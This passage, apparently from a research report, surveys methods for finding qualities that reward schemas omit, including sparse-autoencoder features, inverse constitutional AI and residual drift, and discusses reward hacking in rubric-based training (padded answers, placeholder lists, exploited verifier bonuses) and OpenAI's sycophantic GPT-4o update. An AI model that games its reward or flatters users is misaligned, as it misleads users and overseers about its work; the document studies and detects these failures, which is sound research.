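1. Sample pairs of options that range from very similar to very different, judged by their embeddings.
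2. Have the language model write reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. Have it group the reasons into themes and turn the leading themes into 10 or 15 named dimensions, with a description of each end.
4. Have it judge which of two options is higher on each dimension, and use a Bradley-Terry model to convert these verdicts into scores.
5. Use a regression to find the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

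The last stage links each name to a direction that a preference model can use. With a direction for "privacy", for example, the method can measure how private any new option is without querying the language model again.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four domains. They measured how much of the variation between options the dimensions captured and compared this with the maximum that the same number of directions could capture.

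| Domain | Dimensions | Examples | Variation captured | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | Social harmony, privacy | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Movies | 10 | Emotional depth, humor | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | Acidity, sweetness | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | Conciseness, actionability | 6.2% | 14.4% |

These percentages describe variation in the embeddings and don't directly measure how accurately choices can be predicted. Embeddings record much that nobody cares about, so dimensions that capture 15% of the variation could include everything that matters to people or miss something important. The figure for chatbot responses may be low partly because Wojtowicz and colleagues compared responses drawn at random from the whole collection, and two of those will often be about different topics.

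A developer could still compare the dimensions with an existing schema. Conciseness, clarity and structure have rough equivalents in HelpSteer. The method also found actionability and emotional resonance for chatbot responses. HelpSteer has no rough equivalent for either, so both would be reasonable candidates for step 5.

### Do these dimensions predict choices?

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments (they published their hypotheses and planned tests in advance). In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose between movies. Each person made 20 choices, and a model predicted each choice from that person's other choices.

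One group in each experiment only made choices. After each choice, the other groups saw the preferences the model had inferred for them on three of the dimensions. Some could remove wrong inferences, while others could correct them on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| What people provided | Compared with | Dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
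| Choices only | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Choices and removals | Same dimensions, choices only | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choices and corrections | Same dimensions, choices only | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these results with settings tuned on other participants, because the cautious settings used during the live experiments understated the benefit.

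The ten directions that capture the most variation in the embeddings are a harder baseline to beat than random directions. The named dimensions predicted choices better than those ten directions on dilemmas and about as well on movies, so limiting the model to dimensions that people can read did not make it less accurate. The named dimensions are evidently useful, but these comparisons do not test whether ten of them are enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues also did not run the experiment on chatbot responses, the domain closest to the schemas that AI developers use.

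People can find a description of their preferences convincing even when it predicts their choices no better, so asking them to approve a list can be misleading. Removing wrong inferences did not improve predictions for movies, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste to the ones based on choices alone.

### Misreported and forgotten reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments, so they give causes that seem plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

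Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behavior resembled outsiders' guesses. If that holds for preferences, a language model's plausible reasons may be nearly as good a source of candidate attributes as people's own, but they would also miss the same ones.

People may not think of a consideration even if they would recognize it as their own. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to write down their objectives for an important decision, and then to mark the relevant ones on a longer list. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives that they later marked as relevant. They rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had written down. A case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm showed the same pattern.

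This is a serious problem for the assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant. If readers forget half of what matters to them, the swapping method will produce many false examples and train a reward model to ignore real preferences. Readers may forget less when explaining a specific choice, though, because seeing two answers side by side can remind them of things they would not think of unprompted.

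Better questions can recover some of what people forget. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) finds that people miss objectives because they consider too narrow a range and do not think deeply enough within it. In the paper's experiments, people listed more objectives, of equal quality, when they saw category names. Challenging them to do better also worked if they were warned that important objectives were missing. Annotators could get a similar warning after giving their first reason. Category names are riskier for explanation mining, because names taken from the schema would steer people back toward it.

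Forgetting also matters less when many people answer. If a consideration has a 2% chance of appearing in any one reason, 1,000 reasons will still contain about 20 mentions, enough to form a group in step 4. Misreported reasons do limited damage because a developer can test each candidate on held-out choices and drop the ones that fail, as with kindness in the invented example.

Pooling people's stated reasons won't reveal an influence that everyone overlooks or prefers not to admit. Even with a thousand more shoppers, probably none would have mentioned position. Their choices would have shown its effect, but only to a researcher who had recorded where each pair lay.

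## What can be discovered from choices alone?

Recording the position of each pair of stockings is easy, but two chatbot responses can differ in thousands of ways, too many to list in advance. Choices are also ambiguous. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. The student probably cared about Brown's small classes and not its earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible causes.

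*What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva and colleagues presents a method that builds a list of features from the responses, then uses many choices to find which features predict what people prefer. The method needs no written reasons and no attribute schema.

### From pairs of responses to named features

An embedding model turns each of the two responses into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list of differences, d, which contains information about how the two texts differ in meaning. But no single number in d corresponds to a quality that a person could name.

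The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must reconstruct d from a few active features. It calculates 32 feature values for each pair, z₁ to z₃₂, and sets all but the largest to zero, which leaves about four per pair. It then approximates d as a weighted sum:

d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a pattern of 1,536 numbers that stays the same for every pair. Training adjusts the patterns and the calculation of the z values to minimize the squared reconstruction error, without using people's choices. Because the network can use only a few patterns at a time, it tends to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as one response using emojis. A positive z means that response A has more of the quality the pattern represents, and a negative z means that response B does.

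**Naming the features.** For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with values in the top 5% and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. To check each description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better, using +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

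The names are approximate. Fidelity averaged only 0.33, and the researchers advise reading examples with a range of values before relying on a name.

**Testing the features against choices.** A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the odds that people prefer response A:

log-odds = α + βz + γL

Here L is the difference in word count between the two responses, included so that the effect of length isn't attributed to a feature. The researchers also convert β into a change in win rate, which is the predicted increase in how often a response wins when it has more of the feature than the other response.

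### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call the features from the first two steps measurable preferences, because the responses differ in them and votes could show whether people care about them. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the votes.

Votes cannot show whether people care about a quality that never differs between the responses, just as the pilots' choices could not show that wind mattered. When the quality never differs, z is always zero in the regression, so every value of β fits the votes equally well.

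How a developer generates responses therefore limits which omissions it can discover. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and its features mostly capture style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to give responses with diverse values, and its features capture content, such as tradition, social justice or the environment. A developer can make this comparison before paying for any votes, because the first two steps don't use votes.

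A quality missing from the 32 features may still vary in the data. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 distinct, nameable ones, while one with 128 produced 72. Across the datasets, larger autoencoders did not predict choices better, so the researchers used 32. A developer looking for omissions may want the longer list, because a quality that matters in 1% of pairs barely affects overall accuracy.

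### How much of the choices do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained directly on the text, which they used to estimate the best possible prediction. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which people chose A than to a random pair in which they chose B, so guessing gives 0.5. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website, HH-RLHF contains comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data use upvotes on comments.

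| Dataset | Reward model | Sparse features | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

A short list of readable features evidently captures much of what drives votes on LMArena, but it misses most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF. Part of that loss comes from the embeddings, since even a model that used all 1,536 of their numbers reached only 0.647 on HH-RLHF. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised this to 0.674, so some of what people cared about depended on the prompt.

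The features also overlap with the reasons people gave. For 5,000 choices in Community Alignment, a language model checked whether the annotator's written explanation mentioned any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked the same number of random inactive features. The autoencoder did not use the explanations. However, the check ignored direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The check therefore shows that the features often concern the right topics, but it doesn't establish that they explain each choice correctly.

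A known limitation of this method is that it would probably not reveal that a schema left out correctness. Text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a statement is true, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest effect on LMArena was a preference against refusals. Refusing a request lowered a response's expected win rate by 31 percentage points, and the two responses differed in this feature in 16% of pairs. In the pairs where this feature had its largest values, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. Voters also tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual content, even after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

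Movva and colleagues then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the winning and losing responses, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other skills, including math and following instructions, did not change significantly.

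This result is stronger evidence than the regression because it shows that the feature can be used to find the votes responsible for a specific fault in a reward model. It doesn't show whether a developer should overrule those voters, which depends on whether people would endorse the preference on reflection.

### When a feature stands in for something else

On Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's expected win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that these responses lost because they raised sustainability when users had asked about something else. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another wanted help building a website and got advice about hosts that use renewable energy. Annotators' politics probably don't explain the drop,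 since 75% of annotators placed themselves at the center or on the left.

The annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance. The method found a topic instead because it embeds only the responses, while relevance depends on both the response and the prompt. A developer who added "avoids sustainability" to the schema would penalize good answers to questions about recycling. The developer could catch this mistake by collecting votes on prompts where sustainability is relevant and checking whether the effect reverses.

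Average effects can also hide disagreement. On the same dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's expected win rate by 48 points, more than any other feature. But when the researchers estimated how this effect varied between annotators, about 18% preferred paragraphs. A similar analysis could detect an omitted attribute, such as humor, whose effects cancel out across readers.

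### Turning the method into a search for omissions

A feature that predicts choices may already be in a developer's schema under another name. To find the ones that are not, the developer can add the schema's own scores to the regression. Movva and colleagues' equation allows any number of controls, but their experiments use only length, so this is an adaptation that they did not test. For a schema of correctness, C, and completeness, K, the equation becomes

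log-odds = α + βz + γ₁(C_A − C_B) + γ₂(K_A − K_B) + γ₃L

Now β measures what the feature adds when the two responses have the same scores and length. It should fall to about zero if the feature only duplicates a listed attribute, but remain if the feature captures something the schema omits.

The medical example, where relevance matters but is not on the list, shows the difference. Suppose the autoencoder finds three features, each correlated at 0.8 with one attribute and otherwise random. The table gives the change in an answer's value per standard deviation of each feature. For simplicity, it ignores length and treats the value as directly observable.

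| Feature | Attribute it reflects | Without schema scores | With schema scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct doses | Correctness | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lists many possible causes | Completeness | 0.08 | 0 |
| Keeps to the question | Relevance | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Including the schema scores in the regression leaves only relevance for the developer to investigate. Without them, the developer would look first at correct doses, which the schema already covers. Including the scores also increases the estimated effect of relevance, because relevant answers in this example tend to be less complete, which hides part of their advantage until the regression accounts for completeness.

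The developer should leave any overall rating, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer, out of the controls, because it reflects unlisted qualities and could hide their effect. Controlling for length can also hide a real preference about length, so the regression is worth running with and without that control. The earlier cautions about noisy attribute scores and about testing many candidates at once also apply.

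*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and often do worse than simpler methods at working with known ones. It cites a test on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did not outperform those using the language model's original representations. So once a candidate feature has been found and named, it still needs fresh ratings and the likelihood-ratio test.

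### Would a second run find the same features?

Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different random starting point, and again with a different embedding model. They report that features generally had close counterparts when the analysis was repeated. For example, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" reappeared as "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". This is some evidence that the features are stable, but they compared only the features' descriptions and did not report what share of features reappeared.

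Much larger autoencoders are less stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They used one trained on 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) as a reference. For one common design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens closely reproduced only 2% of the reference's features, and one trained on 50 million reproduced 29%. Both reconstructed their input nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features.

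These percentages don't carry over directly to an autoencoder with 32 features trained on pairs of responses. But retraining one that small takes little compute, so a developer can train it ten times and be more suspicious of a candidate that appears in only one run than of one that appears in all ten.

### Compressing choices into written principles

Another approach uses a language model to propose rules that could explain people's choices. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting with the feedback and searching for the principles.

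A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to each pair, and either votes for a response or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that don't help predict people's choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

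As a test, the researchers reversed every human choice in the AlpacaEval dataset. GPT-4o's own preferences agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. When GPT-4o followed principles that the method had extracted from other reversed choices, agreement rose to 61%. The principles therefore contained information about the choices beyond the model's own preferences.

Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broad principles. Movva and colleagues compared its top ten features with those from their own method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles also missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses. But 21 of them stayed significant when the regression included both methods' features, so a developer could learn something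 from using both. The 10% cutoff is a drawback in a search for omissions because it removes considerations that rarely apply but matter a great deal when they do.

The results depend heavily on the language model. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested six models on three datasets. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which one it favored only about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of a single model. Different models also extracted different principles from the same choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well.

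A language model that reads a constitution can fill the gaps with its own judgment, so good predictions do not show that the constitution is complete. Clifford and colleagues compared using such a model as a judge with taking a simple majority vote among the principles. The judge correctly predicted 64.5% of people's choices and the majority vote 60.7%, and the two agreed on only 73% of pairs. Some of the judge's advantage may have come from considerations missing from the constitution. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, the scores were closer, at 65.5% and 64.6%. The majority vote is better for detecting omissions because it gives the model less room to add its own criteria.

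### Directions without names

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for separate preferences without describing them in words. For about 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtract the losing response's embedding from the winning one's, then apply principal component analysis to the differences. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a reward model that scores a response by how far its embedding lies along that direction. The paper calls these decomposed reward models.

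The directions mostly reflect how responses differ rather than what people prefer. Let d be the winner's embedding minus the loser's. The analysis depends on the products of pairs of entries in d. Reversing a vote changes d to −d, which leaves every product unchanged. Apart from a correction for the average difference, the method would find the same directions if every vote had gone the other way. Each direction's sign is also arbitrary for this reason, so a direction related to humor could reward jokes or penalize them. Choices affect the results through the embeddings, if these come from a model already trained on preferences, and through the weights a developer later gives the directions.

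Luo and colleagues matched directions to known qualities by testing the first 100 on labeled examples. With embeddings from the smaller of their two reward models, the best direction for humor picked the right response 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model. The 96.4% figure is inflated because they chose the best of the 100 directions using the test examples. They also used five labeled examples of each quality to weight all 100 directions. Average accuracy across five qualities was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary reward model. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to combine. With the larger reward model, the better kind of random direction achieved only about a third of the gain.

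This approach can confirm that the embeddings contain a quality the developer already has examples of, but it is much less useful for discovering an unknown one. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each direction captures, and naming the directions afterward may not work well. When Movva and colleagues replaced their sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis but kept the same naming procedure, an average of 4.6 of 32 directions received distinct, reliable descriptions, compared with 18.0 for the autoencoder.

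Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same embeddings gives the same directions, except that their signs may flip. Different embeddings can give considerably different directions. Humor matched the tenth direction best with the smaller reward model, but the eighth and thirty-eighth with the larger one. A developer could add such directions to a regression alongside the schema's scores. Better predictions would suggest that the schema lacks something, but someone would still have to read the responses at both ends of each direction to work out what.

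## How would a missing attribute show up as reward hacking?

Training can also reveal a missing attribute, because optimization pushes responses toward whatever raises the schema score, including changes that people dislike and the schema ignores. The model is reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. If a missing attribute is the cause, people's holistic judgments should stall or fall as the score rises, the average residual should drift below zero, and the losses should be concentrated in qualities the schema doesn't score.

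### Residual drift in the medical example

In the medical example, an answer's true value is H = 0.5C + 0.3K + 0.4R, where C is correctness, K is completeness and R is relevance. Fitting the schema without relevance scores gives 0.5C + 0.1K.

Suppose training on this schema raises K by 2 standard deviations, lowers R by 2 and leaves C unchanged. The schema predicts a gain of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the true value changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the mean residual falls from 0 to −0.4. The stages in between are invented.

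| Stage | Change in K | Change in R | Predicted change | True change | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | +1 | −0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Later | +1.5 | −1.1 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| End | +2 | −2 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Relevance falls from the start, but the residual doesn't move at first, because the fitted weight on completeness already accounts for the relevance that more complete answers usually lose. The residual drifts only when training breaks that relationship. With the true weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the residual would already have been −0.2 at the early stage and −0.8 at the end.

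The developer has to keep the weights and intercept from before training, because refitting the regression to the new answers would force their average residual back to zero and hide the drift.

The same conflict appears in pairwise comparisons. If the spread of the answers stays the same and their qualities vary independently, the schema would score the trained model's answer higher than the original model's in about 61% of pairs at the end of training, while readers would prefer it in about 42%.

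A developer can watch for these signs at any point in training, not only at the limit that the theorems on incomplete proxies describe. But drift alone does not show that an attribute is missing, because a verifier that gives undeserved credit would also raise the score without raising the value of the answers.

### Separating verifier errors from rubric faults

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two causes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. In each field they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

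A reference panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but was not used in training. On responses from before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger verifier agreed on 92% in both fields.

The panel made two comparisons possible:

- **Verifier failure.** The panel and the training verifier apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any difference comes from the grading.
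- **Rubric-design limits.** The panel's models compare the trained and untrained models' responses with the rubric and then without it. A reversal suggests that the rubric leaves out or underweights something.

The researchers measured verifier failure as the share, by rubric weight, of criteria newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

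The mistakes fell into three groups. The verifier accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion (36%), inferred something the response never stated (35%), or accepted a related idea or a response on the same general topic (29%). The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

### When better grading does not fix the problem

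The medical run with the stronger verifier is the most informative about omissions, because grading errors played a smaller part in it. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Both methods produced a majority on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority favored the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

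The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column shows results from the same analysis on HealthBench.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
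| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness rose and relevance fell, as in the medical example, though conciseness fell much further.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or go off topic.

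After training, responses met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many criteria a response met. The extra errors therefore seem to come from answers being longer and containing more claims.

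HealthBench's rubrics put less weight on inclusion (76.1%) and more on avoidance (22.5%), and the conflict between the two kinds of judgment was weaker there. This fits the explanation, although the questions also differed.

A developer who relied on HealthBench scores would have missed the problem, because a second rubric can leave out the same attribute as the first. The trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, even though the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly worse overall.

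The researchers describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. They did not add penalties to the rubrics and retrain the model, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models. They repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found the same growth in verifier failure. In these runs, they did not test whether larger models would show the same conflict with rubric-free judges.

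### Missing from the rubric, or just outweighed?

A quality can also decline when the rubric lists it but gives it little weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria of chat rubrics into five dimensions and tracked each during training. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stayed flat. When they used regression to remove the part of the style score that other dimensions predicted, the remaining part clearly fell.

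Criteria about conciseness made up a third of the style dimension's weight, and their scores fell too. The model was adding irrelevant or redundant material to meet more of the other criteria. Conciseness was already on the list, so the developer's first step would be to change its weight or the combining rule rather than add another attribute.

A developer can test for both faults before training by damaging some answers on purpose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making one kind of change at a time and recording its effect on the rubric reward. For comparison, a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point.

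| Change to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The criteria omitted any prohibition on the unnecessary test. Naming an item earned several times the reward lost by leaving out the most important advice.

A developer could test for relevance the same way, by inserting paragraphs about unrelated conditions into good answers and checking whether the score falls. This test requires the developer to suspect a particular omission first, whereas residual drift can reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

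### Hacking that exploits the verifier

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied verifier errors by introducing them deliberately. In their environment, CHERRL, one model scores each response against a rubric. A second model adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. The score without the bonus serves as the measure of quality.

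Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The divergence tended to start earlier when the feature had accompanied good answers from the beginning, probably because training reinforced the two together.

The model did not exploit the bonus in the other two runs, possibly because it rarely produced those features in those domains. A flaw can therefore stay hidden for a whole training run but cause problems in a longer one or on different prompts.

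CHERRL's clean score uses the same rubric as the total score. An attribute missing from the rubric would be missing from both, so the gap between them would not reveal it.

The researchers also built an AI agent that looked for hacking in the training logs without access to the clean score. It compared early and late responses and located the start of hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The same comparison could also expose the loss of an unlisted quality, but the researchers did not test this.

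Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence without planting an error. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini went on to reach 72%. On scientific questions, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

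A constant bias could not explain this, because a verifier that always gave ten points too many would raise its whole curve, and the two curves would still move together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model's errors could have changed as the answers changed. But the answers also pointed to hacking. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question ran to the length limit.

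The next table compares the signs of verifier errors with those of a missing attribute.

| Measurement | The model exploits verifier errors | The rubric omits an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training verifier | Rises | Rises |
| Score from a stronger verifier with the same rubric | Stalls or falls | Rises |
| Holistic judgments | Stall or fall | Stall or fall |
| New credit that stronger verifiers reject | A large or growing share | A small, steady share |
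| Mean residual, using the stronger verifier's scores | Stays near zero | Drifts below zero |
| Where answers get worse | On listed criteria wrongly marked as met | On qualities that no criterion covers |
| Effect of training with a better verifier | Removes most of the problem | Leaves the problem in place |

Real training runs can have both a missing attribute and grading errors. In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading removed more than half of the decline in each field, and grading errors could still explain some of the rest.

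A wrong rule for combining attributes can produce the same signs as a missing attribute. The matched-pair test can distinguish the two by comparing answers from the trained and untrained models that meet exactly the same criteria according to the stronger verifier.

Warning systems that depend on the rubric will probably miss omissions. The same study tested a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no verifier. It compares the probability the model assigns to a response with and without the rubric in its prompt. A shrinking gap means the model's ordinary behavior has moved closer to what it would write with the rubric in view. The measure closely followed the panel's rubric-based scores, and using it to decide when to stop would have ended the weak-verifier runs near their peak. But with the stronger verifier, it kept improving to the end of training, although the rubric-free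 judges preferred the untrained model.

### Selecting texts by stated criteria

Some qualities may be hard to put into any rubric. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* examines what happens to them when stated criteria determine which texts win. It compares two models of people's preferences. The articulated model used only a text's scores on criteria written in words or code, while the full model also learned from the text itself.

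The first test used groups of human-written texts, such as several answers to one question, from which people had already chosen. The full model picked people's choice more often than the articulated model in 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for predicting citations of academic papers and 6 points for predicting upvotes on stories. When the two models chose different papers, the full model's pick was 4.4 times as likely as the articulated model's to match the recorded choice.

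For each prompt, they then collected 18 texts generated by three families of language models under six sets of instructions, and added human-written texts. They ranked the whole pool with both preference models and checked where each model's top-ranked text placed in the other's ranking.

On average, the full model's top-ranked option was at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking. The articulated model's top-ranked option was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, where a random choice would average the 50th. Selecting by stated criteria therefore lost much of the value measured by the full model.

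One prompt was for a story about a necromancer. The articulated model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, which was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff. The full model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's choice around 10th out of 22.

The asymmetry is consistent with a missing attribute, because the full model can account for the stated criteria, while the articulated model has no information about anything else. But no people judged the generated texts, so the full model's ranking could be wrong. The experiment also only selected among finished texts and did not train a model on either ranking. Reinforcement learning could do more damage because it can produce texts unlike any in the pool, but the researchers left that test to future work.

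An earlier version of the experiment found no difference. It used 16 candidates per prompt from a single model at a single setting, and they were so similar in quality that every candidate scored the same on a third of the criteria. A developer who checks for missing attributes with such similar samples could wrongly conclude that none are missing.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

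OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which is similar to an attribute schema. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

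Before release, offline evaluations generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. It released the update because of the positive user data, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

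The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behavior to block a release even when user tests looked good.

The GPT‑4o case fits the expected pattern in one respect, since the measured qualities looked good while an unmeasured one got worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

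However, users' holistic judgments gave no warning. Flattery can please people at the time, so comparing the reward with users' immediate approval might have shown no conflict. The expert testers also knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, so they had another standard to judge the model against. Holistic judgments can reveal an omission only if the people giving them notice the missing quality and take it into account.

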